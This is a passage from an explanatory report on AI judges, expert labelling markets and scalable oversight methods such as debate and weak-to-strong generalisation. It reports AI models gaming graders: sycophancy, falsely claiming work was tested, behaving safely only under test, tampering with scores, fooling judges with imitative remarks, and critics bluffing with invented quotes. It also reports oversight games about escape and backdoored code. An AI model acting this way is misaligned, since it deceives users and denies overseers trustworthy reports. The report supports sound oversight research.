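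The episode is therefore evidence against using quick user ratings as a reward, but it provides little evidence about AI judges. An AI judge could still cause the same fault, since the reward model for Claude 2 also favoured agreement.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, but neither measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

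### Remedies

Lee and colleagues showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the verdicts, which cancels out a preference for one position but doubles the number of judgments. In the MT-Bench tests, giving GPT-4 a few worked examples raised the share of consistent verdicts from 65% to 77.5%.

Correcting for length works well on a leaderboard but less well in training. With AlpacaEval's correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 42% with concise answers and 52% with wordy ones, compared with 23% and 64% without it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length penalty during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. One possible reason is that a model that can't exploit length can still exploit other weaknesses.

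Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each overrate 10% of answers, their mistakes are unrelated, and the developer always uses the lower of their two scores. An answer then gets too high a score only if both judges overrate it, which happens 1% of the time, so the pair performs like the 99% judge in the first table. If both overrate the same answers, the second judge adds nothing. Thomas Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that using several reward models cautiously almost eliminated over-optimisation when picking the best of n answers. With reinforcement learning, they also needed a small penalty for drift. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that similar groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not end it, because the models shared some mistakes.

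Reference answers made cheap judges much more accurate on JudgeBench, and they had already helped in the MT-Bench tests. On a small set of maths problems in those tests, GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 cases. When it first solved each problem itself and used its solution as a reference, it misjudged three.

Penalties for drift keep a model close to its starting point, where the judge is more reliable. Gao and colleagues found that in their experiments such a penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. A developer still has to decide how much drift to allow, and the judge's scores can't guide that decision because they keep rising after quality has peaked.

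Fresh human labels can show where that peak is and correct the reward as the model changes. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training. Their system for playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

Buying more labels of the same kind brings slow progress. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on how much a model can gain in a simplified version of the problem:

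Gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is the permitted drift, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit, so allowing more drift than the comparisons can support does not raise it. If p is 1 and drift is not the constraint, 1,000 comparisons permit a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million permit at most 5.4σ, which is only 38% more.

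Aouad and colleagues tested the shape of this curve with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and the shape fitted the results closely. Their proof assumes that nobody uses information about quality when choosing which answers to compare. A developer may therefore learn more from each label by asking people to check the answers that the judge currently scores highest, because overrated answers are concentrated there.

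### Which faults customers would notice

Companies have a reason to fix faults that annoy customers or cost money. Padded answers take longer to read and cost more to generate, and a customer would spot an empty answer at once. Sycophancy is harder to fix through customer pressure, because users in OpenAI's trial liked the model that the company soon had to withdraw. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releasing a model and to allow behaviour problems to block a release.

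Customers are much less likely to notice a confident wrong answer or a false claim that work is finished and tested. Redwood Research's essay reports such false claims in current models. The company's own figures may not reveal these faults either. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models in controlled tests learned to overstate their confidence, to behave safely only when a situation looked like a test, and to tamper with a score they could access. In some cases, the shortcut became more common while the ordinary performance score stayed the same or improved. Some shortcuts also became harder to remove once the models had learned them.

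Firms care about these hidden faults. OpenAI helped measure reward-seeking in its own model, and a business that relies on an AI agent will eventually discover some of the work the agent never did. Beam's developers went further and used their forecasts to choose rewards that suppress misbehaviour, but this worked only for misbehaviour that a grader could detect.

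## Why spending on expert human labelling has grown

Companies that sell human judgement to AI developers have grown very fast, which suggests that AI feedback has not replaced it. Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to help train AI models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents that The Information saw. That was 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the money came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which also use AI judges in training.

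### How much developers spend on people

The 70% compares Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 with its revenue in all of 2025. It implies that Mercor took in about $361 million in 2025 and that its average monthly revenue was 3.4 times as high in the first half of 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's article, mistakenly gives the 70% as year-on-year growth, which makes the rise look smaller than it was.

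According to the same summary, Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would come to about $410 million for the six months. Sacra's *Mercor* puts average pay at more than $85 an hour. At that rate, $410 million buys at most 4.8 million hours of work, or about 4,600 people working full time over the same six months. The pay figure may be older than the revenue figure, so this estimate is rough. Still, OpenAI used only about 40 contractors to label answers for InstructGPT in 2022.

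In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). The valuation is weaker evidence of growth in spending on expert labelling than Mercor's revenue is, because the company wants to sell much more to ordinary businesses and forecasts that foundation-model developers will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

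The figures for Mercor's rivals are less reliable. TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises a technology talk show, gives 2024 revenue for the labelling companies Surge AI and Scale AI, and *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives Surge's 2025 revenue. Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* has estimates for Scale and for Turing, which supplies software engineers and training data. The Information reported in April 2026 on Handshake, a job site for graduates that now also sells AI training work. Some of these figures are annualised (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12), which for a growing company gives a higher number than the past year's actual revenue.

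| Company | Earlier revenue | Later revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | About $361 million in 2025 | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | The Information |
| Surge AI | Over $1 billion in 2024 | $1.4 billion in 2025 | TBPN Digest; Moreau |
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024 | $1.5 billion annualised | TBPN Digest; Sacra |
| Turing | About $120 million in 2023 | $300 million in 2024 | Sacra |
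| Handshake, AI training only | $5–10 million annualised, spring 2025 | Nearly $1 billion annualised, spring 2026 | The Information |

Some of this growth came from customers switching suppliers. Palazzolo and Weinberg reported in *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI* that Meta agreed in 2025 to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Sacra says that OpenAI and Google then stopped using Scale. After a data breach at Mercor in March 2026, Meta paused its work with Mercor, which helped Handshake. But switching cannot explain all of the growth, because Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $35 million at the end of 2024 to $2 billion in June 2026. Together with Handshake's growth, that is an increase of almost $3 billion, about twice what Sacra estimates Scale was earning from all its customers.

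*How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a 2025 TIME investigation that put each major developer's spending on human data at roughly $1 billion a year. Developers' total budgets have also grown, so people could be doing a smaller share of the judging even though developers spend more on their work.

### What the experts produce

For a report in The Verge, the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do expert labelling. A Chinese version of the report, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), attributes the demand for this labelling to the lack of an automatic check on work such as financial analysis or advertising. Developers therefore pay professionals to specify in detail what good work must contain.

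Some of the people Dzieza met write tasks and rubrics, and others check the rubrics. Some write an ideal answer, which the industry calls a golden output, and explain each step so that an AI can learn from the reasoning. Fortune (2026) describes Mercor contractors applying rubrics by hand to AI-written financial memos and legal briefs, so AI judges have not taken over all the grading.

Developers sometimes want only tasks, known as stumpers, that their current models fail. For larger projects, Mercor has teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers act as the staff of an invented company, for example a mining firm deciding whether to go into data centres. They produce a hundred or more emails, forecasts and other documents. A second team uses these to devise tasks that a model working inside the simulated company fails, then writes rubrics and reference answers for them.

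The subjects that experts are hired for have changed too. One of Mercor's early jobs was to find 25 Olympiad medallists within 24 hours to help improve AI at competition maths. By September 2025 this kind of work was largely over, according to TBPN Digest, and demand was moving to professional work such as financial analysis, which is harder to score.

### How four hours become 4,000 grades

Here is an invented example. A lawyer spends four hours on a question about whether a tenant can end a lease early. The lawyer writes the question, a model answer and a rubric with 15 criteria, such as finding the break clause and working out the last date for giving notice. Each time the question comes up in training, the model writes 16 answers and an AI judge grades them by the rubric. Suppose the question comes up ten times in a training run, and the developer uses it in 25 runs, counting small trials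 and later models:

16 answers × 10 times × 25 runs = 4,000 graded answers

If the judge checks each criterion separately, it gives 60,000 verdicts.

At $85 an hour, the lawyer's four hours cost $340, or 8.5 cents per graded answer. Grading all the answers by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 667 hours and cost about $57,000. If the AI judge reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500 for each answer, the 4,000 grades would cost $2.20 with Claude Haiku 5.5 or $176 with Claude Fable 5.2 at Anthropic's current prices, both less than the cost of the lawyer's time.

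Cheap AI judging can therefore increase the demand for experts, because an hour they spend on a rubric influences far more training than an hour spent grading answers. Their mistakes also do more damage. A wrong criterion would distort all 4,000 grades, which is a good reason to pay a second expert to check the rubric.

The 4,000 grades are much less useful than grades on 4,000 different questions. Once the model meets every criterion every time, all its answers get the same score. A method like DeepSeek's relies on differences between those scores, so it can no longer use that question to improve the model. The developer then needs someone to write a harder one. Better models can therefore use up expert work faster, which helps explain why developers pay for questions that stump them.

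### Expert pay and what happened to generalists

Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour in October 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks median advertised rates on each platform's public job board. AI Productivity, a minor website, reports much lower pay for generalists at Mercor in late 2025.

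| Work | Hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Law, medicine and finance, highest-paying platform | $300 | AITraining.jobs |
| Law, medicine and finance, lowest-paying platform | $24 | AITraining.jobs |
| Generalist on a Mercor project | $16, down from $21 | AI Productivity |

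Advertised rates can overstate what experts earn. One person Dzieza interviewed took a second project that was almost identical to an earlier one, but the tasks were harder and it paid $8 an hour less. A retail specialist's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, which cuts the pay per task by 56% even at the same hourly rate. Others worked unpaid because they feared losing their place. If such cuts are common, the amount of expert work has grown faster than the spending on it.

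The retail specialist also began asking chatbots how to write a task that the chatbots would fail, although the data companies forbid this. Some of the human expertise that developers buy therefore comes from AI, so spending on people slightly overstates how much human judgement developers are getting.

Earlier crowd labelling paid large numbers of people small sums to do short, simple tasks. Its best-known marketplace, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, opened in 2005. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that Amazon announced it would permanently close the service on 30 September 2026 but gave no specific reason.

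AI had taken over some of the simple tasks on Mechanical Turk, which may have contributed to Amazon's decision to shut it down. But Amazon had also stopped accepting new customers for two related services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk*, so it may have been leaving the business for other reasons, such as competition from specialist suppliers. Some insurance and travel firms still relied on Mechanical Turk's workers, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*.

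Elon Musk's company xAI offers clearer evidence of a move from generalists to experts. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 people as it cut back on generalist "AI tutors" and planned to increase its number of specialists tenfold, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* puts the labelling team at 1,500 before the cuts. But by June 2026 xAI had paused hiring specialists for its chatbot Grok, according to Miller's *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (2026).

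Generalist work continues. Experts make up only 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. Dzieza also met a former online tutor who listens to recorded conversations at a tenth of normal speed and marks, to the millisecond, when each person starts and stops talking.

### Do AI judges replace experts or need them?

One explanation for the spending is that developers now use AI feedback for the easy labels and people for the hard ones. This fits xAI's layoffs and the demand for tasks that models fail. It explains why the work has become more expert, but not why total spending has risen. Using AI for the easy labels would by itself have reduced spending, so developers must also have found new uses for people.

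Experts and AI judges may instead be complements: each makes the other more useful, so buyers want more of one when the other gets cheaper. At the data company Snorkel AI, for example, experts design scenarios and scoring criteria, while AI models do much of the quality checking, according to 中财网's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026). Deutscher (2026) reported in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* that Snorkel's annualised revenue rose from about $20 million to more than $350 million in a year, and that it raised $350 million in September 2026.

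If Snorkel's division of labour is typical, scalable oversight in the 2016 sense is already a large business. AI judges make scarce expert time go further, and optimists can fairly count this as a success. But Snorkel sells more than rubrics, and people elsewhere still grade many answers by hand, so nobody can credit the whole increase in spending to this arrangement.

Much of the money may also have little to do with feedback. Developers pay experts to write evaluations, which measure what a model can do but need not affect its training. They also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces or software where AI agents practise. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), by Mercor's chief executive, lists both among the uses for the new funding. Mercor bought Deeptune in July 2026 because Deeptune's team had recreated hundreds of business applications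 for agents to practise on. To train agents, developers also buy real company records, which need not contain anyone's opinion of an AI's answer. OOAK, a Paris startup, has passed $100 million in annualised revenue by selling them such records, according to *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026).

茄子 reports that some researchers think training environments could replace human feedback in certain cases. Mercor maintains that complex, high-risk fields such as law will still need experts, although it has an obvious interest in saying so. Environments and human feedback also overlap. Mercor's invented companies come with rubrics because a program can check whether an agent has filed a form correctly, but not whether its advice to a mining company is sound. A developer that buys an environment may therefore also be buying a good deal of expert judgement for an AI judge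 to apply.

The idea that AI took the easy labels accounts best for the cuts to generalist work, while complementarity accounts best for the growth in rubric writing. Revenue totals don't show how much of the rest went on evaluations and environments. More detailed figures could settle the matter:

| Figure | If AI took only the easy labels | If experts and AI judges are complements | If growth is mostly evaluations and environments |
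|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours spent grading by hand | Rise | Fall relative to hours spent on rubrics | Change little |
| AI-graded training answers per expert hour | Change little | Rise sharply | Change little |
| Share of spending on evaluations and environments that programs score | Small | Small | Large |

To find out whether AI is replacing experts, a developer would also have to track how much expert time the same subject needs from year to year. Suppose reaching a certain standard on tenancy questions took 1,000 hours of lawyers' time last year and 300 this year. AI feedback might then be replacing most of the lawyers' work on tenancy, even if the developer hired more lawyers overall to cover tax and immigration. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States that involve work nobody has yet evaluated AI models on, so spending could keep rising in this way for years.

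AI feedback has therefore not replaced skilled human judgement across the industry. It may have reduced how much human judgement developers need for each task, but the published figures cannot show this.

### What the experts cannot supply

All this labelling depends on somebody who can recognise a good answer. The lawyer can write a rubric for the tenancy question only if they know what the answer should include. If they overlook a relevant statute, a model that finds it gets no credit for doing so, however many times an AI judge applies the rubric. Even stumpers are too hard only for the model and not for the person who sets them, who must also be able to write the rubric and a reference answer.

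Questions that stump models will become harder to write as models improve, and Dzieza's interviewees already find writing them difficult. Developers can continue without the medallists in competition maths because a program can often check the answer, but they would have no such check in law if models became better than the lawyers who write the rubrics.

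## Methods meant for supervision beyond human ability

The scalable oversight methods that critics say firms left unused are mainly iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling, debate and weak-to-strong generalisation. Each is meant to let people, or weaker AI models, train a system whose work they could not judge alone. Debate has the strongest evidence so far. In 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind showed that it can reduce reward hacking during training, but only on mathematics problems with known answers.

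### Four ways to judge one codebase

Suppose a model has rewritten a bank's payment system in 200,000 lines of code, and the bank needs to know whether an attacker could steal money through it. No engineer there can understand the whole program.

Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, builds an answer out of smaller ones:

1. A person splits the question into parts, such as whether anyone can log in without a password or make a transfer above the limit.
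2. Copies of a trusted model answer these smaller questions, and the person combines the answers.
3. Developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person repeats the process with copies of the new model, which can each handle a bigger question.

If the first model can judge only 200 lines and a person can combine ten answers at a time, three rounds are enough to cover all 200,000 lines. Mistakes can also build up quickly. If each of the first answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the verdict needs all of them to be right, a verdict on 2,000 lines would depend on at least one wrong answer about 10% of the time. For a verdict on 20,000 lines, this rises to about 63%.

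Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling the same year. It also breaks a hard evaluation into parts that people can supervise, as Overman and Bayati note in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), but here the AI helpers assist a person who is judging another model's work. The bank's engineers might use ordinary RLHF to train one assistant to find bugs and another to explain what a function does. With this help they could judge whole components, and their judgements would train a reward model for the system that writes the code. Leike later described in his talks a plan to repeat this process with better assistants, and CriticGPT is an example of one step.

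In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue in front of a judge, and training rewards the one the judge sides with. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example that fits the bank well. A critic claims that a function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The model that wrote the code defends it by tracing the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to a shared library, and the model cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

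Weak-to-strong generalisation needs no arguments or assistants. A weaker supervisor labels pieces of code as safe or unsafe, with some mistakes, and developers train a stronger model on those labels. The hope is that the stronger model already has a good grasp of what a security hole is, so the labels only have to show it which question to answer. It might then ignore many of the supervisor's mistakes instead of copying them. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

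Gap recovered = (result − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model after training on correct labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a strong model that reaches 75% after training on the supervisor's labels has recovered half of the 30-point gap.

### Sandwiching

Tests like the medical example that Bowman and colleagues took from Ajeya Cotra are called sandwiching. The model is better at the task than one group of people but worse than a second group, who mark the results. At the bank, people who cannot program could use a model to help them decide which parts of the code are unsafe, and security engineers would mark their decisions.

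Most recent experiments replace the non-experts with a weak AI model and the experts with an answer key. This makes the tests cheap and exact but confines them to subjects such as mathematics and code, where a developer could train on the answer key directly. A weak model may also be easier or harder to mislead than a person.

### How a capability gap affects oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how often a weaker AI model can oversee a stronger one. They set up four games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and had many models play both roles. They then gave every model a separate rating for each role, as in chess:

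P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer rated 400 points lower than its opponent in the game would win about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues also took ratings of models' general ability from a public leaderboard of chatbots. They used the relation between general ability and skill at each game to estimate how well oversight would work across a gap of 400 points in general ability.

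| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The success rates fall further when the system under oversight is stronger. Debate's lead also overstates its advantage, because a judge choosing between two sides would be right about half of the time by guessing. More encouragingly for debate, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge.

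The estimates allow for a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. In an invented example, the rules of a game favour the overseer so much that it is evenly matched with a system 400 points above it in general ability. Overseeing that system in a single step then succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the chain succeeds 52% of the time. If the rules favour neither side, one step succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two succeeds only 6% of the time. A chain therefore helps only when the game favours the overseer.

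### Whether a debate helps the judge

Early experiments suggested that debate helps most when the judge is missing information. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The same year, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton found smaller and less consistent gains when the judge could see everything. Some of the earlier benefit may have come just from debaters quoting the right passage. Such quoting could still be valuable at the bank, where the judge may look at any of the code but doesn't have time to read it all.

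*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges who could see the whole task. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem and argued for its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic first said whether it agreed with the answer and then argued its case. The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts, on a score that weights correct and incorrect answers equally.

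| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

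In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's approval rate for wrong answers was 7 to 10 percentage points lower. This is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a developer could get most of the benefit from one critique.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the two failures to the critic and the judge together. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could easily test for both conditions before relying on debate.

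People may benefit from debate more consistently than AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgements in five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for a randomly assigned statement.

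This is a real gain for non-experts, but they still chose wrongly more than four times in ten. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that rise could easily be chance. A weighted vote among several people gave the best result, at 65.3%.

The AI judges were more accurate to begin with and gained less. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall may be due to chance. Using groups of identical AI judges did not help either. When they discussed a question, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The title's contrast is therefore a fair summary of most settings, but some AI judges do benefit.

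### Training with debate

An experiment that only measures a judge's accuracy cannot show whether debate survives reinforcement learning, in which the debaters learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this directly. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge:

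1. The model writes a solution.
2. A second copy of the model writes a short critique of it.
3. The judge reads both and decides eight times whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.

If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

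Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. It began inserting remarks that imitated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

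Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the peak accuracy lost by training without an answer key, or (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6). Staying near the peak matters more than this small gain, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

The result depended on limiting the length of critiques. Without a limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long text by writing more and more, and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it might stop a critic from explaining a subtle fault in a payment system. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Debate training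 also took more steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver.

Other researchers have had less success preventing judge hacking. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems and also raised accuracy, but their critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues themselves think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

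Kenton and colleagues say that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it grades. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) examines whether this gap matters more than the judge's quality. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned school mathematics from AI judges without an answer key. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 66% to 78% and accuracy stayed at 61%. Training on the correct answers instead of a judge's verdicts raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

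Across 12 combinations of model and judge, better judges were generally fooled less, and the size of the gap between model and judge did not explain how fast the hacking happened. However, all but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they graded. The results are therefore more useful for choosing a judge for today's training than for learning how to oversee a much stronger system.

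### When nobody can find the flaw

In theory, debate can make a judge's work remarkably small. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much of a debate a judge has to read. Suppose a claim depends on a computation with about a million basic logical operations. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other points to one that is wrong. The judge reads the location and checks that single operation:

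Bits to read ≤ log₂(number of operations) + 3

For about a million operations, this comes to 23 bits, which is less than three letters of ordinary text. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the mistake.

Real debaters have limits, which a dishonest debater can exploit by making an obfuscated argument, one that both sides may know is wrong even though neither can find the faulty step. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments.

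The standard example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors could take too long for any computer. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals and asserts that no interval contains one. An honest opponent knows that one of these assertions is false but cannot tell which. If the judge expects the opponent to point to the mistake, the dishonest debater will probably win.

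The same thing could happen at the bank. The author might split the claim that the system is safe into claims about ten parts, then split each part into ten smaller ones, and so on. A critic may have good reason to think the system is unsafe, perhaps because money went missing in a test. But if the critic can only guess where the fault is, it has a one in a thousand chance of finding the right part after three rounds.

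### What the newer protocols prove and assume

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the critic estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true instead of having to find the flaw. The author must then pick a claim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches a question a person can answer. The author gets a larger reward the further off the estimate was.

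Suppose exactly one of the bank's ten parts is unsafe and neither side knows which. The critic can say without contradiction that each part is 90% likely to be safe and that the whole system is certainly unsafe. The author gains little by challenging an estimate, because most parts are safe and the critic was only ten percentage points off. After another split into ten, the error falls to about one point. The author therefore no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from both sides.

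The protocol guarantees that an honest author with a suitable argument can win against any critic. It also guarantees that an honest critic can, on average, match any dishonest author without needing much more computing power, provided the author makes only a few smaller claims at a time.

A suitable argument has to meet two conditions. The author must be able to answer every smaller question correctly, and the argument must be stable, which means that small doubts about the parts cannot cause large doubts about the whole:

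Chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × chance that any given part is wrong

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

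The theorem guarantees an honest author an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds after the opening one. With ρ = 4 and three such rounds, that minimum is only 1/256, which in practice may be hard to detect amid the random variation of ordinary training.

The three who corrected the theorem then worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol, presented in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). One debater, the author, says which of the smaller claims are true, and the other, the critic, first checks how sensitive the conclusion is to a mistake in any of them. If the conclusion is too sensitive, the author loses. Otherwise the critic picks a claim at random, favouring those that matter most, and the debate continues on that claim. In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other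 side does. In the earlier one, the critic's guarantee held only on average, and its best strategy depended on the author's.

If the author's answer is wrong, one run of this debate exposes it with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. For example, if the debate has three rounds (d = 3), the author makes 99 smaller claims in each round, and ρ is 4, that probability is at least 1/64. About 190 runs would then expose a wrong answer 95% of the time, whereas checking every claim at the lowest level would take 99³, or about 970,000, checks.

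The saving disappears if every claim has to be true, because ρ then equals the number of claims, 99 in this example, and the debate needs as much work as checking everything. Long proofs are usually like this, because one invalid step ruins the proof. The claim that no part of a payment system lets an attacker in is also like this. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

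An author can sometimes avoid the problem with a different kind of argument. Many overlapping tests of the payment system, for example, would provide evidence that still holds if one test is faulty. But that evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that the system probably works, and the system could still have the one flaw a determined attacker needs.

All these proofs also assume that the person judging the last small question gets it right. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the judge sometimes makes a mistake and the debaters have to learn from the verdicts. In ordinary learning from labels, each wrong label eventually causes about one extra mistake. In debate, there are problems where the debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional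 to d × k. Lechner and colleagues also construct cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating ones would learn them after a few mistakes. These are worst cases, and ordinary tasks may be easier, but they show that training can fail even when the protocol is sound as a game.

### Weak labels and scarce experts

Weak-to-strong generalisation has less theory behind it and a much more uneven record. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2023 that a strong model can outperform the weaker model that labelled its training data. Later work has tried to close more of the gap between the weaker model's performance and what the strong model could achieve if trained on correct labels.

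In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic announced the results as *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. A model with half a billion parameters supplied the labels, and one with 4 billion learned from them. Two of the researchers had recovered 23% of the performance gap after spending seven days adjusting four earlier methods. The agents recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

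Those figures probably overstate how well the method works. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered. Calculating that requires the correct labels, which nobody would have for work beyond human ability. In other tests the agents found shortcuts, such as assuming that the most common answer to a maths problem was correct. Their best method also worked on new sets of maths and coding problems, but another of their methods failed on code.

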